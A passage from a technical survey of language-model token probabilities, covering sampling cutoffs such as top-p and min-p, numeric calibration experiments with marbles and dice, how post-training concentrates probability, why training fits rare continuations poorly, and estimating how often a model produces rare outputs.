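- Min-p discards any token that has less than a set fraction, such as 5%, of the top token's probability.

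In the example above, at a temperature of 1, top-k with k = 10 keeps exactly the ten valid tokens. The same k would keep invalid tokens in a context with only three valid ones, and drop valid tokens in a context with 300. Top-p at 95% keeps the top token and five alternatives, while min-p with a fraction of 5% keeps only the top token.

The result also depends on whether the system changes the temperature first. If it raises the temperature to 1.5 before applying top-p at 95%, top-p keeps all ten valid tokens and about 8,800 invalid ones. *Top-H Decoding* (2025) describes this weakness of top-p at high temperatures. Min-p with a fraction of 5% still keeps only the top token.

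In La Rosa's experiment, cutoffs restored most of the accuracy that fragile models lost at high temperature. On the four fragile models he tested with cutoffs, the best rule brought accuracy at a temperature of 1.3 to within six points of accuracy at 0.7. This is good evidence that the tail caused the failures, although he identified the best rule only after seeing the results. On the models that kept their accuracy, no cutoff improved on plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0.

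No rule of this kind can correct the order. If a model ranks "medication" above "guest", any cutoff that keeps "guest" also keeps "medication".

### How small losses compound

Even a mild mixing of valid and invalid tokens can greatly reduce precision, recall or both over a long text, because each multiplies across steps. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call a step hard if high precision always requires discarding at least a fixed share of the valid continuations.

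Suppose a text has 20 hard steps, and reaching 95% precision at any of them means excluding at least 10% of the valid continuations. If 80% of the finished texts must be valid, at most four steps can have precision below 95%, because five would bring the total below 80% (0.95^5 is about 77%). Each of the other 16 steps excludes at least 10% of the valid continuations, so at most 0.9^16, or about 19%, of the valid texts remain reachable. With 100 hard steps, the limit is about 0.004%.

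The theorem gives the general limit:

reachable share ≤ exp(−ρ × (m − ln(1/(1 − δ)) / η))

Here m is the number of hard steps and 1 − δ is the required share of valid texts. A hard step is one where a precision of at least e^−η limits recall to at most e^−ρ. In the example, η is 0.051 and ρ is 0.105. If the expression in the inner brackets is negative, the theorem sets no limit.

The proof assumes that the system picks uniformly among the tokens it keeps, which ordinary samplers do not do. In the temperature example, keeping all 10,010 tokens gives a precision of 0.1%, because only ten of them are valid. But a sampler that uses the model's probabilities at temperature 1 picks a valid token 99% of the time. The theorem therefore limits what a cutoff can achieve by rank alone, and it overstates the harm when the invalid tokens that the cutoff keeps have very little total probability.

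A second theorem covers sampling with the model's probabilities. It assumes that every valid token ranks above every invalid one, and that each token's probability is a fixed fraction of the probability of the token ranked just above it. Diversity here means the effective number of equally likely valid answers divided by the actual number of valid answers.

Suppose each step has two valid tokens, and each token has a tenth of the probability of the one ranked above it. The sampler then picks a valid token 99% of the time, but 91% of its valid picks are the top-ranked token. Diversity is 68% after one step and 2% after ten. As the required validity approaches 100%, the theorem's upper limit on diversity falls by half at every step with a choice.

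Real probabilities do not follow such a regular pattern, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues present the theorem as an explanation of the mechanism rather than a description of actual models. The results of their digit experiment agree with the theorem over the short lengths they could calculate exactly. As the sequences grew from two digits to four, keeping Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's answers valid required a greater loss of diversity.

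## Stated odds: marbles, dice and rare numbers

When a text calls for a random US state or digit, every valid answer should be equally likely, but other texts imply unequal probabilities. For example, two fair dice match 1 time in 6, so a model continuing a story about such a roll should arguably assign a matching pair a probability of about 17%.

In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) tested whether next-token probabilities match the odds in the text. In one example, Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the text stops just before the colour of the marble he grabs. Red should get a probability of 50.3%, but OpenAI's gpt-4o gave it 99.7%.

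### The problems and the score

About 165,000 of the problems concern colours, using five templates about marbles, shirts, paint and similar objects, with every pair of colours presented in both orders. Another 33,600 use other words; in one, lightning strikes one tree in a grove of 17 spruces and 99 cedars. The remaining 4,500 or so ask for a number drawn from a short range, such as 2, 3 or 4, with each number equally likely.

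In the colour and word problems, both numbers come from the same range (1 to 10, 10 to 100, or 100 to 999), so the less likely outcome always has a chance of at least 1 in 11. The problems therefore cannot show how models treat very rare outcomes.

Lovering and colleagues tested eight openly available models, each in a base and a post-trained version, and four post-trained OpenAI models. They told the post-trained models to match their probabilities to the numbers in the text. For each option, they added up the probabilities of its common spellings, such as "red" and "Red".

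Their calibration score is the Wasserstein distance, which for two options amounts to

score = √((q₁ − p₁)² + (q₂ − p₂)²)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the stated odds, and q₁ and q₂ are the model's probabilities. A perfect score is 0. A model that puts all its probability on one option when the other is nearly certain scores about 1.4.

### A bag with 51 purple and 98 white marbles

Of the 149 marbles in this bag, 51 are purple, the less likely colour, so a calibrated model should give purple a probability of 34.2%. The post-trained models gave very different answers when the text listed purple first.

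| | Purple (51) | White (98) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated odds | 34.2% | 65.8% | 0 |
| gpt-4o | 24.5% | 75.5% | 0.14 |
| gpt-4-turbo | 1.4% | 98.5% | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7% | 27.9% | 0.51 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.93 |

Over many draws from this bag, the right probabilities would have an average log loss of 0.93 bits per draw, compared with 0.96 for gpt-4o's and 1 for an even split. Although gpt-4-turbo correctly favoured white, its loss would be 2.1 bits, because it gave purple a probability of only 1.4% and purple would come up in a third of the draws.

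With the colours swapped, so that the bag held 51 white and 98 purple marbles, Llama gave white a probability of 2.7% and purple 95.5%. It favoured purple in both texts, although purple was less likely than white in the original.

### Models against simple rules

Lovering and colleagues compared the models with rules that ignore most of the information in the text. These are the average scores on the colour problems:

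| Rule or post-trained model | Average score |
|---|---|
| 70% on the option with the larger number | 0.15 |
| Random probabilities | 0.27 |
| gpt-3.5 (best model) | 0.30 |
| gpt-4o | 0.40 |
| 100% on the option with the larger number | 0.47 |
| Yi-1.5-34B (worst model) | 0.55 |
| 100% on the option listed first | 0.71 |

No model beat the random rule. Its probabilities always fall between 27% and 73%, so it never makes the extreme errors that the models often made. Six of the twelve models beat the rule that puts all the probability on the larger number, but none did so on the word problems.

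Many errors depended on details that should not matter. When purple came before white, gpt-4o-mini favoured purple in all 100 problems, whatever the numbers. When white came first, it favoured the colour with the larger number in 99 of 100. Other models leaned towards the option listed second. Three of the models still scored poorly when the researchers tried 500 new introductions and 500 new templates.

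*Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), an update from the researchers' company, Kensho, tests newer models on 10,000 new problems each. With its reasoning switched off, gpt-5.2 always favoured the larger number, while gpt-4.1-mini almost always favoured the first option. Neither strategy gives the less likely outcome a probability that matches its stated odds.

### How post-training concentrates probability

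A base model can continue the marble sentence with many words other than the two colours. In the colour problems, base versions gave the two colours a combined probability of 30% to 54%. Post-trained versions gave them 54% to 100%, so post-training made the models more likely to choose a valid answer.

But post-training also concentrated the probability on one option. In the interval problems, the base versions gave their most probable number 28% on average and the post-trained versions gave theirs 66%, when the right figure was 23%. Both versions favoured the same number in 48% of these problems, so post-training often strengthened a preference that the base model already had.

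The score counts a low combined probability as an error, which makes base models look worse on the colour problems. The interval problems allow a fairer comparison, because base models gave the valid numbers a combined probability of 82% to 96%. Their average scores on these problems were 0.13 to 0.21, compared with 0.22 to 0.71 for the post-trained versions.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, traced the change through the training of OLMo 2, a model whose developers released every stage. They gave each version five target distributions, drew 200 answers for each, and measured the total variation distance from the target. The average distance rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable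 answers.

Not all further training has this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 with further pretraining, mainly on code, had a distance of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for the original base model and 0.54 for the post-trained one. The base models were also unreliable, since all three that Jang and colleagues compared with post-trained versions failed both uneven five-option targets.

Raising the temperature cannot always undo this concentration. When Jang and colleagues told gpt-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A in all 200 calls. On some targets, the raw scores of its top two options were so far apart that producing a 70/30 split would take a temperature near 17, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

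### Common and rare numbers

Some numbers appear in text far more often than others. Numbers ending in 5, for example, are more common than those ending in 7. Lovering and colleagues therefore tested whether the calibration score was related to how common the numbers in a problem were.

The models' training data was not public, so they used Dolma, an open collection of 3 trillion tokens, as a stand-in. They counted each number with a space on either side, so that "51" inside "1519" would not count. They then defined the frequency gap of a problem:

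frequency gap = log |count of one number − count of the other|

This formula uses the difference between the counts, not their ratio. Two numbers that occur 2,000,000 and 1,900,000 times have a larger gap than two that occur 10,000 and 1,000 times, although the counts in the second pair differ by a factor of ten. A large gap therefore does not mean that one of the numbers is rare.

For base models, larger gaps went with worse calibration. The rank correlations with the score were 0.55 to 0.71 on the colour problems and 0.46 to 0.65 on the word problems. For seven of the twelve post-trained models, larger gaps went with better calibration on colours, with correlations from −0.24 to −0.61. But the correlation was 0.57 for Llama, positive for two Mistral models, and near zero for the other two models. On the word problems, only four post-trained models showed a clear effect.

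Lovering and colleagues do not establish a cause, and the odds could produce both patterns. Small numbers tend to be more common in text, so a pair such as 10 and 99 probably has a larger frequency gap than 98 and 99, but it also has more unequal odds. A base model that splits its probability almost evenly is nearly right for 98 and 99 but far off for 10 and 99, where the right split is 9% to 91%. A post-trained model that puts all its probability on the larger number is off by 50 percentage points for 98 and 99 but only 9 for 10 and 99.

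This explanation also fits the exceptions reasonably well. On the colour problems, Llama's post-trained version concentrated its probability less than any other, and its correlation resembled a base model's. The explanation does not fit the interval problems, where all valid numbers are equally likely and larger gaps went with somewhat better calibration in base models.

A direct test would keep the odds the same and change only how common the numbers are, for example by comparing 20 and 40 marbles with 23 and 46. Without such a comparison, the correlations are weak evidence that rare numbers themselves make calibration worse.

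### Should token probabilities match the odds?

Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that the right output depends on the task. Someone who has to predict a draw from the bag of 51 purple and 98 white marbles should always say "white", which is right 65.8% of the time. Saying "white" 65.8% of the time and "purple" otherwise is right only 55% of the time. On this view, putting all the probability on one answer is not an error if the model's task is to give its best guess.

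This defence could justify gpt-4-turbo's 98.5% on white, but not gpt-4o-mini's 99.8% on purple, which was the worse guess. The post-trained models were also asked in their prompts to match the odds, not to predict the draw.

Base models learn to match text, which may not follow the stated odds. Wagner and Abend cite the finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Similarly, an author may put one red marble among 99 blue ones because a character is about to draw the red one. A base model that gave red more than 1% could then be predicting stories accurately, even though the chance of drawing red from a real bag is 1%.

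Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state the probabilities in its answer. In tests by Jang and colleagues, the distributions gpt-4o described had an average distance of 0.03 from the targets, compared with at least 0.43 when it gave one answer per call. This is an easy test, since the prompt contained the target. On 100 survey questions where the prompt did not contain the target, the described distributions had a distance of 0.22 from people's real answers, compared with 0.46 for pooled answers from simulated respondents.

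Some tasks require a model to act at random itself, which takes more than describing the odds. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, with equal probability, in 1,024 separate calls. An attacker who knows the pattern will target the server inspected least often. If the model inspected all four equally often, 75% of attacks would succeed. The success rate was 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.5 Flash.

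Base models also do better in games that reward unpredictability. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) tested models in a game of hide and seek where the seeker could see the model's probabilities and searched the most likely hiding place. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model escaped 75.5% of the time, and its post-trained version escaped 31% of the time. A perfectly random player would escape about 86% of the time.

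### Training models to sample

Post-training does not have to concentrate probability. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) trained three base models on tasks with many valid answers. On multiple-choice tasks from sources outside the training data, the tuned models had lower log loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other.

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 post-trained models to draw numbers from named mathematical distributions. They used 24 types of distribution for training and kept 12 others for testing. Some test types resembled the training ones, but others were new, such as a distribution with four peaks. Another was effectively a loaded die, with a stated probability for each of six outcomes.

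One training method gives the model the correct probability for every possible next token. Suppose the target distribution assigns 20% to 10, 30% to 12 and 50% to 25, and each digit is a token. The first digit should be "1" or "2" with a probability of 50% each. After "1", the digit "0" should get 40% and "2" should get 60%. The other method draws numbers from the target distribution and trains the model on them with ordinary log loss. It needs more examples because each example shows only one possible answer.

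Baldelli and colleagues scored each model by drawing 1,000 numbers from it for each test prompt, sorting them, and comparing each with the value expected at that rank. They divided the average difference by the distance between the target's 5th and 95th percentiles. The table gives the median of this error across the 12 unseen types.

| Model | Before training | Trained on probabilities | Trained on drawn numbers |
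|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The improvement on unseen types is good evidence that the models learned more than a set of memorised distributions. It is much weaker evidence about rare outcomes, because an outcome with a 1 in 10,000 chance would usually not appear in 1,000 draws. For continuous distributions, the training targets also replaced the most extreme 0.1% at each end with the nearest allowed value.

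A single bad draw can also heavily affect the score. Before training, GPT-OSS-20B once returned about 10³¹ as a draw from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, where values above 6 have a chance of less than 1 in 10,000. This made the average error for the prompt enormous, although taking the median across types removes most of the effect.

Some of the improvement carried over to ordinary language. For requests such as "Name a random city", Qwen3-14B originally put 90% of its probability on an average of 3.5 first tokens. After training on probabilities, it spread that 90% over an average of 536, and the proportion of different answers among 100 draws rose from 11% to 49%. But variety fell in three of the 12 models, and GPT-OSS-20B's more varied answers to open-ended prompts were less useful. Arithmetic reasoning also got worse overall.

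Baldelli and colleagues note that when someone can write down the distribution, an ordinary random number generator is exact and uses less compute than a language model. Training is more useful for requests such as naming a random city, where nobody has listed the valid answers.

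## Why training fits common continuations first

Pretraining reduces a model's log loss, and correcting the probability of a common continuation reduces that loss far more than correcting the probability of a rare one. Rare continuations also appear so seldom that the training text contains little information about their true probabilities. Both facts help explain why a model can be well calibrated on likely continuations but wrong by large factors on rare ones.

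### The loss argument

Suppose a model gives its top token 60% in a large group of cases, and that token comes next in 70% of them. Raising the probability to 70% throughout the group would lower the log loss. According to the loss argument, training tends to remove errors of this kind. The argument has three premises:

- Whenever a model is miscalibrated, some correction to its probabilities would lower its log loss.
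- The model can make the correction if it is simple, meaning that a small addition to the model could work out when to apply it.
- Training continues until no simple correction would lower the loss by much.

Log loss over any group of cases is lowest when the stated probability equals the observed frequency, so whenever the two differ, some correction would lower the loss. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* extends this argument to the meaning of whole answers and proves that a model is calibrated exactly when no correction from a matching family would lower its loss. The paper then assumes, without proof, that pretraining leaves none of these "easy wins". This assumption is fairly weak, since it requires only that the model can't be improved in simple ways, not that it is the best possible.

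*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) supports the premise about simple corrections with a theorem. If a small network can pick out a group of cases where a large network's predicted probabilities of an event are too low, attaching it to the large network and raising those predictions gives a slightly larger network with a lower loss. Loss cannot fall below zero, so adding a few nodes can substantially lower the best achievable loss at only a limited number of sizes. At every other size, a network with nearly the lowest loss for its size has no such group left to correct.

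For any group that a network with k nodes can pick out, the theorem guarantees that

share of cases in the group × |observed frequency − average prediction| ≤ √(α + ε)

Here ε is the amount by which the large network's loss exceeds the lowest possible for its size. We can make α as small as we like, but the guarantee can fail for up to (k + 2)/α network sizes. If the right-hand side is 0.01, predictions can be off by at most five percentage points for a group with 20% of the cases, but by any amount for a group with 1%.

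The guarantee is also almost useless for rare events. Suppose a small network has 100 nodes and a large one has the lowest possible loss for its size. Ruling out a gap of ten percentage points across all cases requires an α of 0.01, which allows about 10,000 exceptional sizes. Ruling out the gap between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 10,000 allows about 41 billion exceptional sizes, so the theorem does not rule out this error in any network with fewer than about 41 billion nodes.

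These figures use squared loss, though Błasiok and colleagues extend the result to log loss. They stress that the theorem is about what networks can represent, not what the usual training algorithms find. The 45 models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested are better evidence about actual training. Corrections fitted afterwards lowered those models' log loss by less than 0.34%.

### What a correction is worth

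The average gain from a correction is

gain = share of cases affected × KL divergence of the stated probability from the true one

With natural logarithms, the gain is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If the true chance is 70% and the model gives 60%, the divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4), or 0.0216 nats.

| Model's probability | True chance | Gain per case (nats) |
|---|---|---|
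| 60% | 70% | 0.0216 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.0207 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 0.0019 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00002 |

The last correction gains about 1,100 times less than the first, even though the rare probability was half its true value and the common one was nearly right. When small probabilities are wrong by the same factor, the gain from correcting each one is roughly proportional to its true value.

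How often a context occurs matters just as much. If a context accounts for one in a million predictions, correcting a continuation's probability there from 60% to 70% lowers the average loss by only 0.00000002 nats. Correcting even a likely continuation therefore reduces the loss very little if its context is rare, unless the same correction also applies to many other contexts.

### One correction for the whole tail

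Errors in the tail can still be worth correcting if one adjustment fixes many of them. Imagine a context with 1,000 rare continuations, each with a true probability of 1 in 10,000. A model gives each one 1 in 20,000, so its total for the tail is 5% instead of 10%. Doubling every probability in the tail, and lowering the others to make room, reduces the expected loss by 0.0207 nats, almost as much as correcting a single continuation's probability from 60% to 70%. A model can learn this as a single adjustment, which may also help in many other contexts.

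A model can get the total probability of the tail right and still divide it wrongly. Suppose the model now gives each of the 1,000 continuations 1 in 10,000, but half of them have a true chance of 1.5 in 10,000 and the other half 0.5 in 10,000. Dividing the tail correctly would lower the average loss by another 0.013 nats. This is still a useful amount, but the model would have to learn which half each continuation belongs to. That is 1,000 separate facts, each lowering the loss by about 0.000013 nats, and the halves would be different in another context.

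General patterns make the task easier because a model that has learned that nouns follow adjectives can lower the probability of thousands of unsuitable tokens at once. Learning the finer distinctions that remain reduces the loss least. The loss argument therefore predicts that models will give the tail about the right total probability but divide it too evenly between sensible and nonsensical continuations. Models trained on LeBrun's artificial language made this kind of error, giving too little probability to rare sentences and too much to scrambled ones.

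### Too few examples

So far we have assumed that a model can learn the true chances from its training text. But that text is only a sample, and the true chance of a token that appears in it once is hard to estimate. If a token appears once in a sample of a million tokens, its true chance could easily be as low as 1 in 40 million or as high as 1 in 180,000.

A model that minimised its training loss perfectly would give worse probabilities, because it would copy the next-token counts in its training text. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compared Pythia models with the counts in the Pile, their training text. The words "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occur there once, so copying the counts would give 100% to the token that followed. Pythia-12B instead spread its probability about as widely as an even choice among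 470 tokens. This was better than copying the count, because many continuations would make sense there.

Cao and colleagues use singletons, items that occur exactly once in the training data, to estimate how quickly more data relieves the shortage. They assume that token frequencies follow a power law, so that the token at rank i has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. In a sample of m tokens, the expected count at rank i is then roughly m/i^α, which falls to 1 at rank m^(1/α). The number of singletons is proportional to that rank, and each singleton makes up 1/m of the sample. The share of the sample that consists of singletons is therefore

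singleton share = C × m^(1/α − 1)

where C depends only on α. A model that generates text by drawing from its training counts would produce a singleton with this probability at each step.

The exponent α was 1.5 for a collection of programming solutions. The singleton share is then proportional to m^(−1/3), so ten times more data cuts it by about half, and cutting it tenfold takes 1,000 times more data. For a collection of stories, α was 1.114, so ten times more data cuts the share by only 21%, because new rare tokens keep appearing as the sample grows.

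The formula does not apply to Wikipedia text, where α was 0.918, because with an unlimited vocabulary the probabilities can add up to 1 only if α is greater than 1. If it were applied anyway, the singleton share would grow with more data. Cao and colleagues also estimated α from the 5,000 most frequent tokens in each collection, which do not include singletons. The theory is therefore a good reason to expect slow progress on prose, but it cannot be used to calculate an exact rate.

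### Entropy calibration

Singletons affect generated text because a model has seen so little of what follows them. In the simplified theory, a model that produces a singleton chooses nearly at random from then on. If the chance of this is 0.1% per token, it has happened in 10% of texts after 100 tokens and in 63% after 1,000. The model's average surprisal on its own text therefore rises with length.

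*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found such a rise in real models. Like Cao and colleagues later, it compared a model's entropy, which is its average surprisal on its own text, with its log loss on human text. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own.

Braverman and colleagues also proved a very loose limit on how far apart the two averages can be. For a model within 0.01 nats per token of the best possible loss, the limit at 100 tokens already exceeds the entropy of a random choice from the whole vocabulary. A near-optimal loss per token therefore guarantees little about long generated texts.

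Entropy calibration differs from token calibration because it depends on contexts the model itself generated. Suppose 0.1% of the tokens in human text are odd ones, such as misprints, and a model also gives odd tokens a total probability of 0.1%, but assigns most of it to the wrong ones. A calibration test that groups all the odd tokens together would show no error. But when the model generates text, its odd tokens lead to contexts unlike any that people write, where its predictions may be much worse.

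A model can also be entropy calibrated by accident, since the test compares only two averages. Too much probability in the tail raises a model's entropy, and too much on the top token lowers it, so the two errors can cancel.

### Why ten billion times more data

Cao and colleagues measured the gap between the two averages in four families of base models, including Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They modeled the gap as proportional to model size raised to a power, so small differences in this exponent can greatly change how the gap varies with size.

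| Exponent | Where it comes from | Gap left after tenfold growth | Growth needed for a tenfold smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | average for prose | 89% | 10²⁰ times |
| −0.10 | theory for stories | 79% | 10¹⁰ times |
| −0.13 | newer models, prose | 74% | 50 million times |
| −0.20 | older models, code | 63% | 100,000 times |
| −0.35 | newer models, code | 45% | 720 times |

Cao and colleagues plotted the gap against the number of parameters. With an exponent of −0.10, making the gap ten times smaller takes 10¹⁰ times as many parameters, because (10¹⁰)^(−0.10) is 1/10. They describe this as 10¹⁰ times more data, which is right only if data and parameters grow in proportion. The figure is also a long extrapolation, since the Qwen2.5 models differ in size by a factor of only 144.

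As the singleton theory predicts, the measured gap shrinks faster on code than on prose, but three collections of text are too few to establish that the power law is the reason. The older families, Llama 2 and Pythia, hardly improved on prose. Cao and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 did better because of changes in their training data, particularly a late stage of training on higher-quality, less varied text. If so, developers can reduce the gap without enormous growth.

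### The curse of ambiguity

A common context can still be hard to fit if it has many possible continuations. More ambiguous next-token distributions are harder to learn, which Zucchet and colleagues call the curse of ambiguity. They measure ambiguity by the effective support size, the exponential of the distribution's entropy in nats. An even choice among eight tokens has an effective support size of 8, while a 90/10 choice between two tokens has an effective support size of about 1.4.

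Part of the difficulty comes from limited data rather than from neural networks. If a context has ten equally likely continuations, it takes 29 examples on average to see each one at least once. With 100 continuations it takes 519, and estimating their probabilities takes many more.

The theory describes further difficulties specific to networks. It models only the output layer, which turns a list of numbers describing the context into a score for every token. In the theory, each context has exactly k possible continuations, all equally likely.

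| Quantity | Dependence on k |
|---|---|
| Number of contexts the layer can store | proportional to 1/k |
| Numbers needed to describe each context | at least 2k |
| Error late in training | proportional to k |
| Extra error from learning from one sampled token at a time | proportional to (k − 1)/k |

Zucchet and colleagues tested these predictions on their artificial language of 2,000 words, in which each word depends on the previous two. Among pairs of words that were equally frequent in training, the model's KL divergence from the true distribution was larger after the more ambiguous pairs. They then changed one part of the training at a time. Adding parameters or training steps helped predictable and ambiguous contexts about equally. Lengthening the list of numbers that enters the output layer helped mainly with ambiguous contexts, and so did showing the model the full true distribution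 instead of one sampled word. The second result is good evidence that a shortage of examples causes some of the error, since the full distribution supplies the information that a single sampled word lacks.

The test on real text is weaker because there was no true distribution to compare with. Zucchet and colleagues instead measured how far the predictions of OLMo-2 1B were from those of OLMo-2 13B at about 51 million positions. The difference was larger in more ambiguous contexts, and its correlation with ambiguity reached 0.61 among contexts of similar estimated frequency. But the 13B model also makes errors, and the comparison can't detect any that the two models share.

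Context frequency was also hard to estimate because most long contexts occur only once. Zucchet and colleagues estimated it by counting how many other contexts had similar internal representations in the 13B model. On the artificial language, these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the true frequencies over all positions, where frequent contexts dominate, but only 0.24 when each distinct context counted once. The control for frequency is therefore unreliable for rare contexts.

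Some of the curse also comes from using KL divergence as the measure. Suppose a model makes the odds of a token 1.5 times too high. If the true chance is 50%, the model gives 60%, and the divergence is 0.020 nats. If the true chance is 99%, the model gives 99.3%, and the divergence is 0.0007 nats. The same error in the odds adds about 28 times more loss in the ambiguous context. The extra loss is real, but a larger divergence doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned the ambiguous context less precisely.

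Izzo found the same pattern by comparing Pythia-12B's predictions with counts from the Pile rather than with a larger model. Among fragments that occur at least 10,000 times, those with more varied next tokens tended to have predictions further from the counts (rank correlation 0.81). For example, one fragment of Java code that ends just before the name of a private variable occurs 14,151 times. Its next tokens have an effective support size of about 310, while the model's prediction had one of about 1,000. The total variation distance between the two distributions was 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1.

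With that many occurrences, a lack of data cannot be the whole explanation. However, Izzo gave the models such fragments with no earlier text, which is uncommon in training. The counts also include every occurrence of a fragment, and most of these are in the middle of a document. Among frequent fragments with varied continuations, the models' probabilities fitted much better for the longer fragments.

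### Does this contradict the artificial-language results?

LeBrun and colleagues compared whole sentences with the same true probability and found larger errors in low-entropy languages. Zucchet and colleagues compared single next-token distributions after contexts with the same frequency, and this difference may explain why LeBrun and colleagues' result appears to contradict the curse of ambiguity.

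Both results can hold because equally rare sentences are longer in a low-entropy language. Suppose a learner's average error is −0.2 nats per token in a low-entropy language and −0.4 in a high-entropy one. A 35-token sentence in the first language then has an error of −7 nats, and an equally rare 13-token sentence in the second has an error of −5.2. By LeBrun's measure, the learner does worse on the low-entropy language, even though its average error per token there is half as large. Comparing the average KL divergence per token across LeBrun's four languages would show whether the curse of ambiguity applies to them too.

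### The limits of the output layer

The output layer could cause errors in the probabilities of rare continuations even with unlimited data. OLMo-2 13B represents each context with 5,120 numbers. Its output layer uses them to score far more than 5,120 tokens, so it cannot set every score independently. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck, and *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) cites four studies as evidence that it restricts models to some extent in practice.

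This limit would affect rare continuations more than common ones. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that a model can identify the most probable token and match its probability as closely as desired, even if it represents each context with only two numbers. Any errors the limit causes would therefore have to fall on the other tokens. We would expect the same pattern from the loss argument, so we can't tell from the pattern alone which cause is at work.

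A direct test counts against the bottleneck as the main cause. Izzo took the next-token counts for about 84,000 contexts and searched for the closest fit that an output layer with 2,560 numbers per context could produce without the rest of the model. This fit was far closer than any Pythia model's, so the output layer could have represented these distributions much better than the models did. But pretraining involves about 300 billion predictions, and Izzo leaves open whether an equally good fit exists for many more contexts.

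The theory of Zucchet and colleagues also suggests that the bottleneck seldom matters in large models. Under ideal conditions, a model that describes each context with 5,120 numbers can assign equal probability to the tokens in any set of up to 2,560. In practice a model needs more numbers, because its descriptions of contexts are not ideal.

Godey and Artzi propose that the output layer also slows learning. During training, a correction for every token's score has to pass back through this layer to reach the rest of the model, and they measured that often only 1% to 5% of its size survives. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, disputes the evidence that this loss harms the model. Murugan points out that the part that does not get through is still useful because it trains the output layer itself. In Murugan's experiments, no alternative route for the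 corrections reliably beat well-tuned standard training.

### Slow learning of rare tokens

Plain gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm, learns the probabilities of rare tokens slowly. After each example, it raises the score of the token that came next and lowers all the others in proportion to their current probabilities. The average change in a token's score is therefore proportional to the difference between its true chance and the model's probability. That difference is 0.1 when the model gives a common token 60% instead of the correct 70%. It is only 0.00005 when the model gives a rare token 1 in 20,000 instead of the correct 1 in 10,000, so the average change in the rare token's score is 2,000 times smaller.

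Developers normally use Adam or similar algorithms, which reduce such differences by rescaling the updates. But in Kar's small model, one of Adam's settings caused most of the error on rare tokens. This is the clearest evidence that the optimiser matters, but it may not apply to large models.

Random variation between training runs could also cause the misfit. Izzo tested this with Pythia models trained several times with different starting values and data orders. For the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, two runs differed from each other more, on average, than a run differed from the counts. For the two larger models tested, the runs differed less from each other than from the counts, so most of the misfit in those models is common to all runs. Slow optimisation remains a possible cause because it would affect every run in the same way. Training a large model on the same text with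 different optimiser settings, and comparing its average probabilities for rare tokens with their frequencies, would test this directly.

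## Estimating how often a model will produce a rare output

The experiments so far tested whether a model's probabilities match how often people write each continuation. How often the model itself will produce some output is a separate question. Suppose people continue "I purchased a" with "cassowary" one time in a million, and a model gives it a probability of 1 in 100,000. That is ten times too high as an estimate of how often people write it. But if the model samples from its probabilities unchanged, it will write "cassowary" after that context 1 time in 100,000, and anyone who can see the next-token distribution can read off this figure.

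This works only for one token after one context. Users supply millions of different contexts, and the outputs that matter are usually whole replies, which can take too many forms to list. Researchers therefore have to estimate the chance of a rare output.

### One in a billion, a billion times a day

If a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a certain output on each query and answers a billion queries a day, it would produce that output once a day on average. About 37% of days would have none, and 26% would have two or more. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that rate, such an output would occur two or three times a day on average.

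The chance in this calculation is an average over queries. An average of one in a billion could mean that every query has that chance, or that one query in a thousand has a chance of one in a million and the rest have none. The expected number of rare outputs is the same in both cases, but in the second, a test that left out the risky queries would never find the output.

### Why plain sampling fails

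The simplest method is to run the model many times and count how often the output appears. If each test has a million runs, an output with a chance of 10⁻¹⁰ would appear in only about 1 in 10,000 tests, and an output with a chance of 10⁻²⁰ would practically never appear, so the estimate for both would almost always be zero. But at a billion queries a day, the first output would occur about every ten days and the second about once in 270 million years.

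If an output never appears in a million runs, that sets an upper limit of about 3 in a million on its probability, at 95% confidence. An output with a higher probability would appear at least once in a million runs more than 95% of the time. This limit is of little use for a model that receives a billion queries a day, because a probability of 3 in a million would still mean about 3,000 occurrences a day.

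### A task with known answers

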